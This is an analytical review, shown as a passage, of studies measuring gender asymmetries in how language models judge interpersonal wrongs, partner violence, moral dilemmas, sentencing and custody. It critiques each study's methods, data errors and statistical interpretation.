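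As a check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score the answers again. The two evaluators agreed on the direction of 97.5% of the 120 gender gaps, which covered ten models, two tracks and six measures. The three disagreements were all in the public track, and two of them concerned severity gaps of 0.1 points or less.

The evaluators agreed less on the size of the gaps. The average full-blame gap in the intimate track was 23 points using Gemini-3-Pro's ratings and 27 using GPT-5.4's. For answers by Gemini-2.5-Pro, the gap was 21 points with the first evaluator and 37 with the second, mainly because GPT-5.4 found full blame in far fewer of the answers to women. The paper reports a correlation of 0.96 between the two sets of gaps, but it pools word counts, five-point ratings and percentages. Full-blame gaps are nearly always larger than severity gaps because of their units, which raises the correlation.

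Replacing one evaluator with another also can't reveal a bias that both share. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro were among the models that treated men more harshly in the main experiment, so a shared bias is plausible.

As a more direct check on this problem, three volunteers with backgrounds in sociology compared 200 pairs of answers, each pair from the same model and scenario, without seeing the original post, the narrator's stated gender or the evaluator's scores. They judged which answer in each pair was more punitive, which was more therapeutic, which was more instructional and which blamed the narrator more clearly, with ties allowed. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.61 to 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The evaluator matched their majority judgment in 76% to 83% of cases, depending on the measure.

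People can see the differences in tone that the evaluator reports. But the paper doesn't state how often the volunteers found the answer to the man harsher, which is the result that matters most. The evaluator and the volunteers disagreed on roughly a fifth of the pairs. If the evaluator exaggerated the harshness towards men in most of those pairs, the true gap would be considerably smaller. A stricter test would replace "boyfriend" and "girlfriend" with "partner" in every answer before anyone scored it.

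### Strangers and coworkers

Most of the gaps were smaller in the public track. The table shows the average difference between answers to men and women in each track, based on Gemini-3-Pro's scores.

| Measure | Higher for | Gap, intimate track | Gap, public track | Public gap as a share of intimate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | men | 0.40 | 0.04 | 9% |
| Full blame | men | 23.0 points | 6.3 points | 27% |
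| Punitive wording | men | 3.3 words | 1.2 words | 37% |
| Empathy | women | 9.0 points | 4.1 points | 45% |
| Instruction | men | 14.3 points | 8.9 points | 63% |
| Therapeutic wording | women | 1.3 words | 0.9 words | 74% |

All ten models still fully blamed men more often than women, but the gap ranged from 1.8 points for Kimi to 11.3 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The smallest of these gaps could be due to chance. The severity gap nearly disappeared, and three models gave women slightly stronger warnings than men.

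Individual answers can differ much more than these averages. In one public scenario, a truck driver meets another vehicle on a narrow cliff road and pretends to be shaking with fear so that the other driver will back up. Kimi praised the performance as "a masterclass in de-escalation under pressure" when the truck driver was a woman, but told the man that "The manipulation is a problem" and warned him about possible fraud or negligence. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate the effect, and it comes from the model with the smallest gap in full blame in public scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how often such contrasts occur.

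The example also shows how hard it is to change only gender. According to Kimi's answer, a frightened woman alone in a large truck would trigger other people's protective instincts. The trick might work better for a woman, so the two drivers may not be doing quite the same thing. That could affect how effective the trick is judged to be, but it doesn't make deceiving another driver more honest.

### Why a smaller public gap is hard to interpret

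The intimate track compares a man who mistreats his girlfriend (MF) with a woman who mistreats her boyfriend (FM), so it has the same limitation as Levy and colleagues' comparison of husbands and wives. In terms of the narrator's effect, b1, and the counter-party's, b2, it measures only the difference:

log-odds(MF) − log-odds(FM) = b2 − b1

The 23-point gap might therefore arise because models are harder on men who do harm, harder on anyone who harms a woman, or both. The paper's title suggests the first explanation, but the intimate track can't distinguish it from the second.

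In the public track only the narrator's gender changes, so its gap reflects b1 alone, at least in principle. Subtracting it from the other track's gap would suggest that about 6 of the 23 points come from the narrator's gender and the other 17 from the partner's. This split would fit the finding by Sharma and colleagues that the counter-party's gender matters more than the narrator's, but it is an inference, because the tracks differ in more than whose gender changes.

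A partner is also a different kind of victim from a stranger or a coworker, so the effect of gender might be stronger between partners even if the victim's gender never changed. The posts also end differently in the two tracks, and only intimate posts always include a request to judge the narrator's reaction. Finally, the cues to the narrator's gender are weaker in the public track, because intimate posts reinforce them with every mention of a boyfriend or girlfriend, at least for readers who assume the couple is heterosexual.

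Models may also assume a gender that the post doesn't give. In another public scenario, the narrator confronts a stranger of unstated gender who seems to be secretly filming people from the ground in a park, and demands to see the phone. Doubao told the female narrator she was right to ask to see "his camera roll", but in its answer to the male narrator it used only "this person" and "they". If models often treat the stranger as male when the narrator is a woman and leave the gender open when the narrator is a man, the public track doesn't isolate the effect of the narrator's gender either.

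The gap in empathy was almost half as large in the public track as in the intimate track, and the gap in instruction was more than half as large. The gap in full blame was about a quarter as large, and the gap in severity almost disappeared. The pattern is much the same in GPT-5.4's scores, with the public gap in instruction at half the intimate one. This may mean that the narrator's gender mainly affects how a model speaks to the narrator, while the victim's gender, or the fact that the victim is a partner, affects how serious the wrong seems. Therapeutic wording doesn't help test this, because its public gap was 74% of the intimate gap by Gemini-3-Pro's count but only about 18% by GPT-5.4's.

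The researchers could settle much of this with their existing templates. They could add women with girlfriends and men with boyfriends to the intimate track, so that it covers all four gender pairings. They could also state the gender of the coworker or driver in the public track, to test whether the victim's gender matters outside a relationship.

### Blame for a failed project

A study with a very different design supports the idea that the asymmetry is strongest between partners. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in twelve situations where being chosen is bad for the person, such as deciding which employee to lay off, which tenant to evict or which of two employees was more accountable for a failed project.

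Each person had a document, such as a performance review, headed by their name and gender. A model judged every pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time. Across 23,991 decisions, the models chose the man 51.3% of the time and the woman 48.7%. The difference is statistically significant, but Rozado calls it mostly inconsequential.

For the failed project, the models showed no significant preference for blaming the man or the woman. Each situation produced about 2,000 decisions, enough for the test to detect in most cases if the models blamed the man more than 53% or 54% of the time. The test could have missed a small lean, but not one about as large as the intimate-track gap in GAMA-Bench.

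Only one of the twelve situations produced a significant difference. When the models judged which partner was more at fault in a relationship dispute, they chose the man more often. They showed no such difference when assigning blame for a conflict between two schoolchildren, so having someone to blame and someone to protect doesn't seem to be enough to produce it.

The contrast also counts against a general tendency to protect women from harm, since the models were about as likely to evict or deport women as men. A more favourable view of women explains the results only slightly better. The models picked the woman 56.4% of the time when being chosen was an advantage, as with a promotion or a loan, but they did not spare her from blame at work.

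The near parity at work is consistent with the public track of GAMA-Bench, where women received gentler answers in disputes that included workplace misconduct. Rozado's models compared two documents and named one person, so their answers couldn't show a difference in empathy or tone. A model could hold Emma and Henry accountable for failed projects equally often and still explain her failure more kindly than his.

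## Partner abuse and violence: who is recognised as a victim

Most of the disputes so far were about the narrator's own conduct, but someone who writes about a cruel partner usually wants to know whether the partner's behaviour is abuse. A model that judges women's wrongs more leniently than men's could miss the abuse of a man by treating his girlfriend's threats as a temporary problem in the relationship. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on posts in which the narrator is the victim and the partner is the perpetrator.

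The posts come from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum with about 16 million members. The researchers selected by hand 475 posts that involve exactly two people, make clear who harmed whom and state both genders. A man harmed a woman in 228 of them, a woman harmed a man in 202, and both people had the same gender in the other 45. A program then changed pronouns, names, family terms and gender tags to produce all four versions of every post.

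In this study, partner violence covers physical, sexual, psychological and economic harm by a current or former partner. The researchers also considered warning signs such as isolation and coercive control. They chose the forum because people there often describe behaviour they may not yet recognise as abuse.

The models were xAI's Grok 3, Google's Gemini 3, Meta's Llama 4 and a GPT model from OpenAI. The prompt cast the model as an expert on abusive relationships and gave both people's genders. It then asked whether the post described partner violence, which kinds of unhealthy behaviour it contained, and whether the perpetrator seemed to want power and control over the victim. For violence and intent, the model could answer yes, no or unclear. Because the prompt already calls one person "the perpetrator", the test measures whether a model rates the conduct as serious enough to count as violence,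 and reveals less about whom the model would blame without that label.

### How often the models recognised violence

The table shows how often each model answered that a post described partner violence. The victim's letter comes first in each code because the victim tells the story.

| Model | Man harms woman (FM) | Woman harms man (MF) | Man harms man (MM) | Woman harms woman (FF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
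| GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 19.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 36.3% | 40.1% |

Prama and colleagues emphasise the perpetrator's gender. In their regression, models are less likely to recognise violence against a man when his girlfriend harms him than when his boyfriend does (MF compared with MM). The odds ratios are 0.50 for GPT, 0.75 for Grok, 0.77 for Llama and 0.83 for Gemini, all statistically significant. These ratios apply only to male victims because the regression includes an interaction term.

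Most people who worry about a double standard are comparing a man whose girlfriend harms him (MF) with a woman whose boyfriend harms her (FM). The gap between these two cases is much smaller, at 4.0 percentage points for GPT, 3.4 for Grok, 0.8 for Gemini and 0.5 for Llama.

GPT recognised violence against the woman in 19 more posts than violence against the man. The difference was 16 posts for Grok, four for Gemini and two for Llama. The study did not measure how much the models' answers vary by chance, but if a tenth of a model's answers changed at random between the two versions, the net difference would rarely exceed roughly 13 or 14 posts. GPT and Grok therefore probably treat female and male victims differently, while the gaps for Gemini and Llama could easily be due to chance.

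Gemini's results also almost certainly contain an error. Its figures for male couples and female couples are identical to two decimal places on all ten measures, from cheating to financial abuse. A model that answered nearly 950 prompts would not produce the same ten totals by coincidence, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other. The duplication carried over into the regression, where Gemini's three ratios for partner violence multiply to 1.00. Its ratio of 0.83 for a female perpetrator may therefore compare men harmed by their girlfriends with the wrong group. Of Gemini's figures, only those for different-sex couples seem safe to use.

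### Separating the perpetrator from the couple

For the other three models, comparing the four versions can separate the effect of each person's gender from the effect of being a same-sex couple. The ratios below are calculated from the published coefficients, and each average combines the two comparisons that change only that person's gender.

| Model | Perpetrator becomes a woman, male victim | Perpetrator becomes a woman, female victim | Average effect of a female perpetrator | Average effect of a female victim |
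|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.24 |
| Grok 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Llama 4 | 0.77 | 1.49 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

Grok has the simplest pattern, which depends only on the perpetrator's gender. It recognised violence in about 20% of posts when the perpetrator was a man and 16% when the perpetrator was a woman, whether the victim was a man or a woman. An association between men and doing harm can explain this pattern, but moral chivalry, the norm of protecting women from harm, can't, because it concerns the victim's gender.

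GPT's recognition of violence seems to depend on both people's genders. It recognised violence least often when a woman harmed a man, and changing either person's gender raised the rate.

By contrast, Llama reported violence in about 31% of posts about different-sex couples, whether the perpetrator was a man or a woman, but in 36% of posts about two men and 40% about two women. Its significant ratio of 0.77 mostly reflects this gap between different-sex and same-sex couples. Averaged over male and female victims, a female perpetrator slightly raises the odds that Llama reports violence.

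Llama may have learned some assumption about same-sex relationships, but the editing is a simpler possible explanation. Over 90% of the original posts were about different-sex couples, so almost every same-sex version is an edited text, while nearly half of the different-sex versions are originals. Editing can also make it unclear who did what. For example, "She said he would regret it if he told anyone" is clear in a story about a man and a woman, but when both people are men it becomes "He said he would regret it if he told anyone", and the threat is hard to follow. Asking people to read a sample of the same-sex versions would show how often this happened.

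### Intent and kinds of harm

The largest gap between the two kinds of different-sex couple was in judgments of intent. Llama identified an intent to exert power and control in 31.9% of posts when a man harmed a woman and 21.7% when a woman harmed a man, a difference of 48 posts that is unlikely to be due to chance. It classified the conduct as violent about equally often in both versions, so it seems to have recognised the harm women did but attributed it less often to a controlling intent. For the other models, the gap in intent ranged from 0.6 percentage points (Gemini) to 4.9 (GPT).

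Llama found intent most often, in 39.9% of posts, when a woman harmed another woman. Typecasting by gender predicts that a woman's wrongs will seem less deliberate, but Llama doesn't appear to treat women that way in general. It found intent less often when a woman's victim was a man, perhaps because it is less likely to treat a woman as able to control a man.

All four models recognised emotional abuse more often when a man harmed a woman, by 0.8 to 4.2 points, the same direction as for violence overall. Physical abuse showed almost no gap, and GPT and Grok reported it slightly more often when the woman was the perpetrator. Physical abuse is less open to interpretation than emotional abuse, and GAMA-Bench likewise had its smallest gap in full blame for minor violence. But each figure for physical abuse is based on 9 to 28 posts, too few to establish that models treat physical violence evenly,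 so the study is mainly evidence about emotional and psychological mistreatment.

Llama reported abuse through technology, such as tracking a partner's phone, in 5.5% of posts about two women and 5.1% of posts about two men, compared with under 2% for different-sex couples. In the regression, the interaction term for this kind of abuse has an odds ratio of 9.3. It is that large because the ratios for the two kinds of different-sex couple are very low, and the interaction has to bring their product back up to roughly 1, the ratio between female and male couples. Prama and colleagues interpret Llama's high interaction terms as a compensatory rise in recognition when both people are women, but the shares don't support that reading, because female couples barely differ from male ones.

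### An unnamed model and no correct answers

The paper calls OpenAI's model "GPT-5o" in the text and "GPT-4o" in the regression results, and it cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5. Both names seem to refer to the same set of answers, because the shares reported for "GPT-5o" on emotional abuse give an odds ratio of 0.837 for a female perpetrator, the same figure reported for "GPT-4o". It is unclear which model produced these answers, so the result may not describe GPT-5.

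This model's headline odds ratio of 0.50, which comes from the regression, should also be treated with caution, because a fall from 17.1% to 12.2% gives an odds ratio of about 0.68. The two methods agree exactly on emotional abuse, where the model could answer only yes or no, but differ where it could also answer "unclear". The regression may therefore have left out the unclear answers, which the percentages count as failures to recognise violence. Calculated from the percentages, the odds ratios for the effect of a female perpetrator on male victims would range from about 0.68 to 0.84 across the four models, instead of from 0.50 to 0.83.

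When a model's answer about a man's situation changes from "yes" to "unclear", the new answer is less certain but doesn't deny that something is wrong. The published results don't distinguish these changes from changes to "no".

No expert judged which of the 475 posts describe partner violence, so the gap between men and women could mean either that GPT misses abuse of some men or that it too readily labels the treatment of women as abuse. The researchers acknowledge that they have no expert judgments to compare against, but they interpret the gap as a tendency to minimise what male victims suffer.

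### The nuclear dilemma in detail

In their question about preventing a nuclear apocalypse, Bolzoni and Capraro gave no details of the situation beyond the act and the victim's gender. They asked each of the ten models each version 50 times, using a new temporary chat each time, and accessed nine of the models through the public website or app. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree that the act is acceptable) to 7 (strongly agree).

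| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 5.08 | 6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.87 | 7.00 | 6.74 | 7.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.32 | 7.00 | 6.94 | 6.98 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.12 | 4.78 | 4.84 | 6.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
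| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last three models treat men and women identically, but this does not show that they are fair, because their answers could not have revealed a bias. Llama 4 Scout and Copilot gave every act the lowest possible rating, so they could not have rated the abuse of a woman any lower. DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted everything.

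Refusals make the gap look smaller than it is in two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro eight times, always on questions about women. If each of Claude Fable 5's refusals counted as "strongly disagree", its average for abusing a woman would fall from 4.79 to about 3.58, and its gap would grow from 0.27 points to about 1.5. That assumption is extreme, but a refusal is closer to disapproval than to a missing answer.

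The dilemma comes from an earlier study of OpenAI's GPT-4, *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024). In that study, GPT-4 rated harassing a woman to prevent the apocalypse as less acceptable (1.00 on average) than harassing a man (3.34) or sacrificing a person (3.61). For abuse, the ratings were 1.0 for a woman and 4.2 for a man. For torture, they were 4.25 and 4.74, a gap that could be due to chance.

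Fulgu and Capraro concluded that GPT-4 learned during post-training to react to harms that feature in debates about gender equality, where abuse and harassment come up more than torture. They argued that human text was an unlikely source of this pattern because few people would rank these acts as GPT-4 did. In a survey they cite, only 13% of participants considered rape worse than homicide.

Only some newer models fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast show a clear gap for abuse and little or no gap for torture, which fits. Mistral Small 4 has a significant gap only for torture. GPT-5.5 has a gap of 5.1 points for abuse, up from 3.2 in GPT-4, and 4.2 points for torture, up from 0.5, so the effect is no longer specific to one politically charged word. Neither study compared a model before and after post-training, so the proposed source remains a conjecture.

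### From the apocalypse to the kitchen table

Fulgu and Capraro worried that harassing someone could not prevent a nuclear war, so they wrote a scenario in which violence would serve a purpose. A bomb will go off unless an expert enters a code that can only be obtained from the body of one innocent person under extreme stress. The expert (Andrew or Amanda) would have to kidnap and hurt that person (Adam or Anna) to get the code. The table shows GPT-4's average ratings of how acceptable this would be, two of them calculated from the published differences.

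| | Adam is the victim | Anna is the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew uses violence | 3.85 | 1.75 |
| Amanda uses violence | 6.40 | 3.10 |

The gap persisted in a more coherent story, so the absurdity of the short question did not cause it. Because the scenario covers all four gender pairings, it also shows that the victim's gender and the perpetrator's gender each affected the rating. On average, a female victim lowered the rating by 2.7 points and a female perpetrator raised it by about 2. The 4.65-point difference between Amanda hurting Adam and Andrew hurting Anna combines these two effects, and the intimate track of GAMA-Bench combines them in a similar way.

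The advantage of the short question over edited Reddit posts is that only one word changes, so a clumsy rewrite or ambiguous pronoun can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer moves from 1.48 to 7.00. This result shows that gender alone can reverse a model's answer.

It doesn't establish how widely that happens, because fifty repetitions show that a model answers one sentence consistently, not whether it would answer others the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap, for example, vanishes when "torture" replaces "abuse", and a post about a boyfriend who reads his girlfriend's messages may contain neither word.

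The dilemma also states that the act is abuse. In an ordinary dispute, the model has to decide from a partial account whether it is, and much of the difference between men and women may arise there. A model can show a gap in one task but not the other. Llama 4 Scout shows no gap in the dilemma, yet Llama 4 was much less likely to find controlling intent when a woman harmed a man, although the two studies may have used different versions of the model. A large gap in the dilemma is a good reason to test a model on real quarrels, but it doesn't establish how large the gap will be there.

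In a further experiment, Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to rank all the acts in one list. It put sacrifice first in 18 of 20 attempts, followed by torture, abuse and harassment, and did not distinguish between male and female victims. The double standard appeared only when GPT-4 was asked about one victim at a time. People tend to show the opposite pattern. FeldmanHall and colleagues' participants showed the clearest preference for protecting women when they had to choose between a man and a woman.

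A user who describes a quarrel at home presents one victim at a time. Asking a chatbot whether it takes men's and women's suffering equally seriously would be more like the ranked list, so a reassuring reply would be poor evidence of how it judges such quarrels.

### Sentences for offenders, blame for victims

*The effect of prompt framing on AI-generated sentencing recommendations* (2026) gave six AI systems, including Copilot, Gemini and Grok, the same case of aggravated assault in a domestic setting, once with a male offender and once with a female one. The systems recommended lower sentences for the woman and rated her as less of a threat to the community.

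The threat ratings suggest one possible reason for the lighter sentence. Sentences partly reflect how dangerous an offender seems, and a model may assume that a woman will do less harm in the future than a man who committed the same assault. That would be a prediction about her behaviour rather than a judgment of blame for the assault.

Models' leniency towards women doesn't seem to extend to all crimes. Bolzoni and Capraro report that Lam and Mesch (2026), in *Virtual Judgments*, found that several current models recommended more lenient treatment for women who had committed partner violence, but not for women who had committed other offences. Rozado compared men and women in twelve situations and found a similar contrast, with a significant difference only in the relationship dispute. Because two such different tasks both showed the difference in couples, it is less likely that models simply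 view women more kindly.

Blame can also fall on the victim. Peleg-Koriat and colleagues (2026), in *Reproduced by the Machine*, examined whether models repeat rape myths, beliefs that shift responsibility for sexual offences onto the victim, when judging cases where someone shares another person's intimate images without consent. According to Omnicuris, a medical-education website, the researchers gave four models ten scenarios that varied the length of the relationship, the victim's role and how much the images exposed. All four models held the perpetrator mainly responsible. Grok 3's answers came closest to the myths, especially in more complex scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were furthest from them. Claude 4 Sonnet often declined to answer when the images were highly revealing.

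These results concern victim-blaming in general and don't show whether men or women would be blamed more. That should be tested, because research on people suggests women may fare worse. Zvi (2022), in *The Double Standard Toward Female and Male Victims of Non-consensual Dissemination*, showed 539 students a case in which an ex-partner had spread intimate images of the victim. Zvi varied the gender of the victim and the ex-partner, and whether the victim had taken the pictures. Students blamed women who had taken the pictures themselves the most, and male students were particularly harsh.

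Benevolent sexism predicts this result, since a woman who photographs herself naked falls short of its ideal. However, the human evidence is mixed. *An Exploration of Victim Blaming and Bystander Intervention*, a review of research on image-based abuse, describes a study in which participants blamed women less than men when someone had secretly photographed up their clothing. The victim in such a case has done nothing that an observer could hold against her. If models have learned both patterns, an average across all kinds of abuse could favour women while hiding harsher treatment of women whose own sexual behaviour is involved.

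### What male and female victims stand to lose

Women suffer partner violence more often than men, but male victims are not rare. *Domestic Violence* (2024), an overview of American law, cites an estimate that 23% of women and 14% of men in the United States have experienced severe physical violence by a partner. These figures alone would make it unsafe for a model to assume that a man who describes abuse is mistaken. Whether the difference between them could justify unequal verdicts on identical stories is a separate question.

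Prama and colleagues point out that men who suffer abuse also face expectations about masculinity that discourage them from seeking help. A chatbot may be the first place where such a man describes the abuse. The GPT model in their study would be about a quarter less likely to call it violence than if a woman told the same story. With Llama or Gemini, the difference would be negligible.

Whether violence is recognised depends more on the model than on the victim's gender. Llama recognised violence in 30.6% of posts in which a woman harmed a man, nearly twice the rate at which GPT recognised it when a man harmed a woman (16.2%). GPT may be missing a great deal of abuse, or Llama may be labelling ordinary unhappiness as violence. If GPT is missing abuse, that would harm women, who make up the larger share of victims, more than the difference of a few percentage points between recognition rates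 for women and men.

The gap also disadvantages some women. Grok and GPT were both less likely to recognise violence by a woman against her girlfriend than violence by a man against his. A campaign to make models recognise male victims more often would not help these women unless it also addressed how models judge female perpetrators.

Developers could close the gap by making a model less likely to recognise violence against women, but that would not help anyone in danger. They could also make it more likely to recognise violence against men, at the risk of labelling more partners as abusers based on one person's account. To choose between these options, developers need expert-labelled posts, so that auditors can count the victims a model misses and the partners it wrongly identifies as abusers for each pairing of genders.

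## Mothers and fathers: dividing parenting time after a divorce

When parents separate, a model may have to judge who should look after the children rather than who was wrong. A parent can lose time with the children for being ill as well as for behaving badly, so this judgment isn't quite a verdict of blame. But it can show whether a model treats the same failing differently in a mother and a father. *Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on a divorce case that experts wrote to fit Czech family law.

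Adam, 42, and Eve, 39, live in Brno with a daughter born in 2013 and a son born in 2016. Both work full-time, and Adam earns slightly more. Eve took parental leave with both children and went back to work in 2019. The couple can't agree on custody, so a court must decide. A second version of the case calls them Parent1 and Parent2 and is otherwise the same.

In the last paragraph of each prompt, one parent has one of nine problems, such as treated depression, heroin use, secret debts or violence. The model has to apply Czech law and state what percentage of time the children should spend with each parent. Each model answered every combination of version, parent and problem 20 times, for a total of 720 answers per model. Depending on the model, 9% to 20% of answers gave no usable split.

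### What the ungendered version adds

The table shows the average share of time, in percent, that each model gave to the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Eve minus Adam | Parent2 minus Parent1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | +4.0 | −1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | +17.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | +7.5 | +2.9 |
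| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | +3.0 | +3.0 |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam. But Harašta and colleagues never swapped the two names, so Eve is always the parent who took leave, earns less and comes second in the text. Parent2 shares these features, so the gap between Parent2 and Parent1 estimates how much the features matter without the names. For Llama, they account for the whole gap between Eve and Adam. The paper states that every model gave Eve more time than the ungendered baseline, but Llama gave her slightly less than that baseline.

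The baseline also helps show whether a model favours the mother or penalises the father. Claude gave Eve 14 points more than Parent2 but Adam almost the same as Parent1, so its gap comes from favouring Eve. GPT-5 nano and Gemini also departed from the baseline more for Eve than for Adam, though by only a few points.

This baseline is not fully neutral because, as Harašta and colleagues acknowledge, a model may guess from the parental leave and lower income that Parent2 is a woman. The baseline would then already include some of the effect of gender, and subtracting the baseline would make that effect look too small.

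The experiment also has no version in which neither parent has a problem. If a model gave every mother five extra points, Eve's share would be five points higher when she has the problem, and Adam's would be five points lower when he has it. This would create a ten-point gap even if the model took the problem equally seriously in both parents. Claude and Llama probably don't favor mothers in general, since they split the time almost equally when either parent had depression or debts.

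### One parent moves the children to Prague

In the relocation case, one parent has moved the children to Prague, about three hours away, and enrolled them in a new school without the other's consent. The table shows the percentage of parenting time for the parent who moved them.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 59.4 | 55.3 | 57.5 | 55.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1 | 70.0 | 34.4 | 65.0 |
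| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3 | 74.1 | 42.4 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 49.4 | 52.2 |

Gemini gave Eve 40.8 points more than Adam for the same move. In the ungendered version, it gave Parent2 22.6 points more than Parent1, so more than half of the gap appears without gendered names. The names add the other 18.3 points, about half by helping the mother (Eve got 9.2 points more than Parent2) and half by hurting the father (Adam got 9.1 points less than Parent1).

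Either nine-point difference could be due to chance, because each average comes from at most 20 answers, and Gemini's answers for Adam, Parent1 and Parent2 had standard deviations of 19 to 22 points.

The gap between the unnamed parents may have a practical cause. Children can't easily divide their week between cities three hours apart, so a model has to choose a main home, and Parent2 once took leave to care for them full-time. But that leave ended in 2019, and the children were about 12 and 9 by 2025, so the leave is a weak reason for a gap of 23 points in Gemini and 31 in Claude.

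### Violence and a probable error

The next table gives Eve's share minus Adam's, in percentage points, for each problem. A minus sign means that Adam did better.

| Problem | GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | +1.3 | +1.2 | +11.9 | 0.0 |
| Heroin use | +2.4 | −14.2 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| Heavy drinking | +4.2 | +2.5 | −2.0 | +2.5 |
| Secret debts | +3.9 | 0.0 | +2.0 | 0.0 |
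| Gaming at night | +0.8 | +8.5 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Physical harm to the children | +5.5 | +58.3 | −0.6 | +10.0 |
| Physical harm to the other parent | +20.3 | +40.6 | +0.8 | +5.9 |
| Controlling the children's contacts | +6.3 | +25.5 | +2.6 | +4.4 |
| Moving the children | −4.2 | +40.9 | +40.8 | +4.4 |

Eve did better in 29 of the 36 comparisons and Adam in four. Adam's only large advantage was in Claude's answers about heroin, where he got 19.4% of the parenting time and Eve got 5.3%. When the parents were called Parent1 and Parent2 instead, they got 19.4% and 10.0%, so about two thirds of that gap appears without the names.

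Claude's figures for violence are hard to believe. It gave Eve 67.9% of the parenting time when she repeatedly bruised Adam and 66.6% when she repeatedly bruised the children, but about 50% when she had debts or depression. Extreme leniency towards mothers might explain why violence didn't reduce Eve's share, but not why she got more time when she was violent than when she had debts or depression.

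A recording error could explain this. Each answer contains two percentages, and the researchers' script had to match them to the right parents. If it reversed them, Eve's real share would be 32.1% when she hurt Adam and 40.0% when she controlled the children's contacts, close to the 30.0% and 38.4% that Parent2 got in the same situations. The model could also have misread who did what. The paper reports no such error. The full text of the answers would help settle the question, but the researchers generally didn't keep it.

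Until someone reruns the test, it is safer to set aside Claude's results for the two kinds of violence and for controlling behaviour. Without them, Claude's average gap between Eve and Adam falls from 17.6 points to about 6.5, and the gap between Parent2 and Parent1 is about 4.2. Most of the evidence that Claude favours Eve because of her name therefore comes from the three doubtful results.

GPT-5 nano's results for harm to the children also depend on very few answers. It gave Eve an average of 5.5% of the parenting time, with a standard deviation of 22.35. Twenty answers would produce those figures if 18 gave her no time, one gave her 10% and one gave her all of it. In the same situation, Llama gave Eve 10% and Adam nothing, but it also gave Parent2 18% and Parent1 nothing, so Eve's name can't explain her advantage.

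Harašta and colleagues call their results preliminary and exploratory. They report averages and standard deviations without significance tests, and they make no causal claim. The results also come from a single case under Czech law. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 64.5% of cases in 2024, down from 86.6% in 2012, and a model told to apply Czech law may partly reproduce that pattern. Its answer could then better predict what a court will do, but the researchers asked how much time the children *should* spend with each parent.

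### How people judge mothers and fathers

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2021), in *Benevolent Sexism in Judges*, ran a more controlled test of relocation decisions with 355 American and Canadian judges. The judges read about a divorced parent with primary custody who had stayed at home with two young children and asked to move them to another city to take a well-paid job. The parent was the mother for some judges and the father for others, and all other facts were the same. The judges allowed the move in 56% of cases with the mother and 42% with the father.

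Caregiving history might explain the difference in the Czech case, but it can't explain this one, because the father had also been the main carer. The gap came mainly from judges who hear all kinds of cases. They allowed 70% of mothers and 48% of fathers to move, while specialists in family and juvenile law allowed 30% of mothers and 26% of fathers. Only 107 specialists took part, so the study could have missed a moderate bias among them.

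Ordinary people also tend to favour mothers. In *Gender Stereotypes Underlie Child Custody Decisions*, Esteves, Costa and colleagues wrote divorce cases in which one parent was warmer towards the children, then swapped the parents' names. Participants in Argentina, Brazil and the United States divided custody on a scale from −3 (sole custody for the worse parent) to 3 (sole custody for the better parent), with 0 for shared custody. The average was 0.50 when the mother was the better parent and 0.00 when the father was. These averages would result if participants shifted custody a quarter of a point towards the better parent and another quarter of a point towards the mother.

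Participants in a follow-up study rated equally caring mothers and fathers as equally warm, but gave the mothers more custody. This counts against the idea that mothers get more custody because people think better of them. Support for shared custody reduced the gap, which suggests that it depends partly on beliefs about who should raise children. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports a similar link in a study by Andrea Miller, in which judges and laypeople who supported traditional gender roles made decisions that pushed women towards caring for the family and men away from it. Only 3% of the judges gave the father more custody time than the mother.

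The same expectations can count against mothers. UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) describes a study in which 1,328 people estimated the danger to a child left alone for less than an hour. They thought the child was in more danger when the parent had left on purpose than when an accident had kept the parent away, although the child's circumstances were identical. They treated a father's absence for work more like an accident, but didn't do the same for a mother's.

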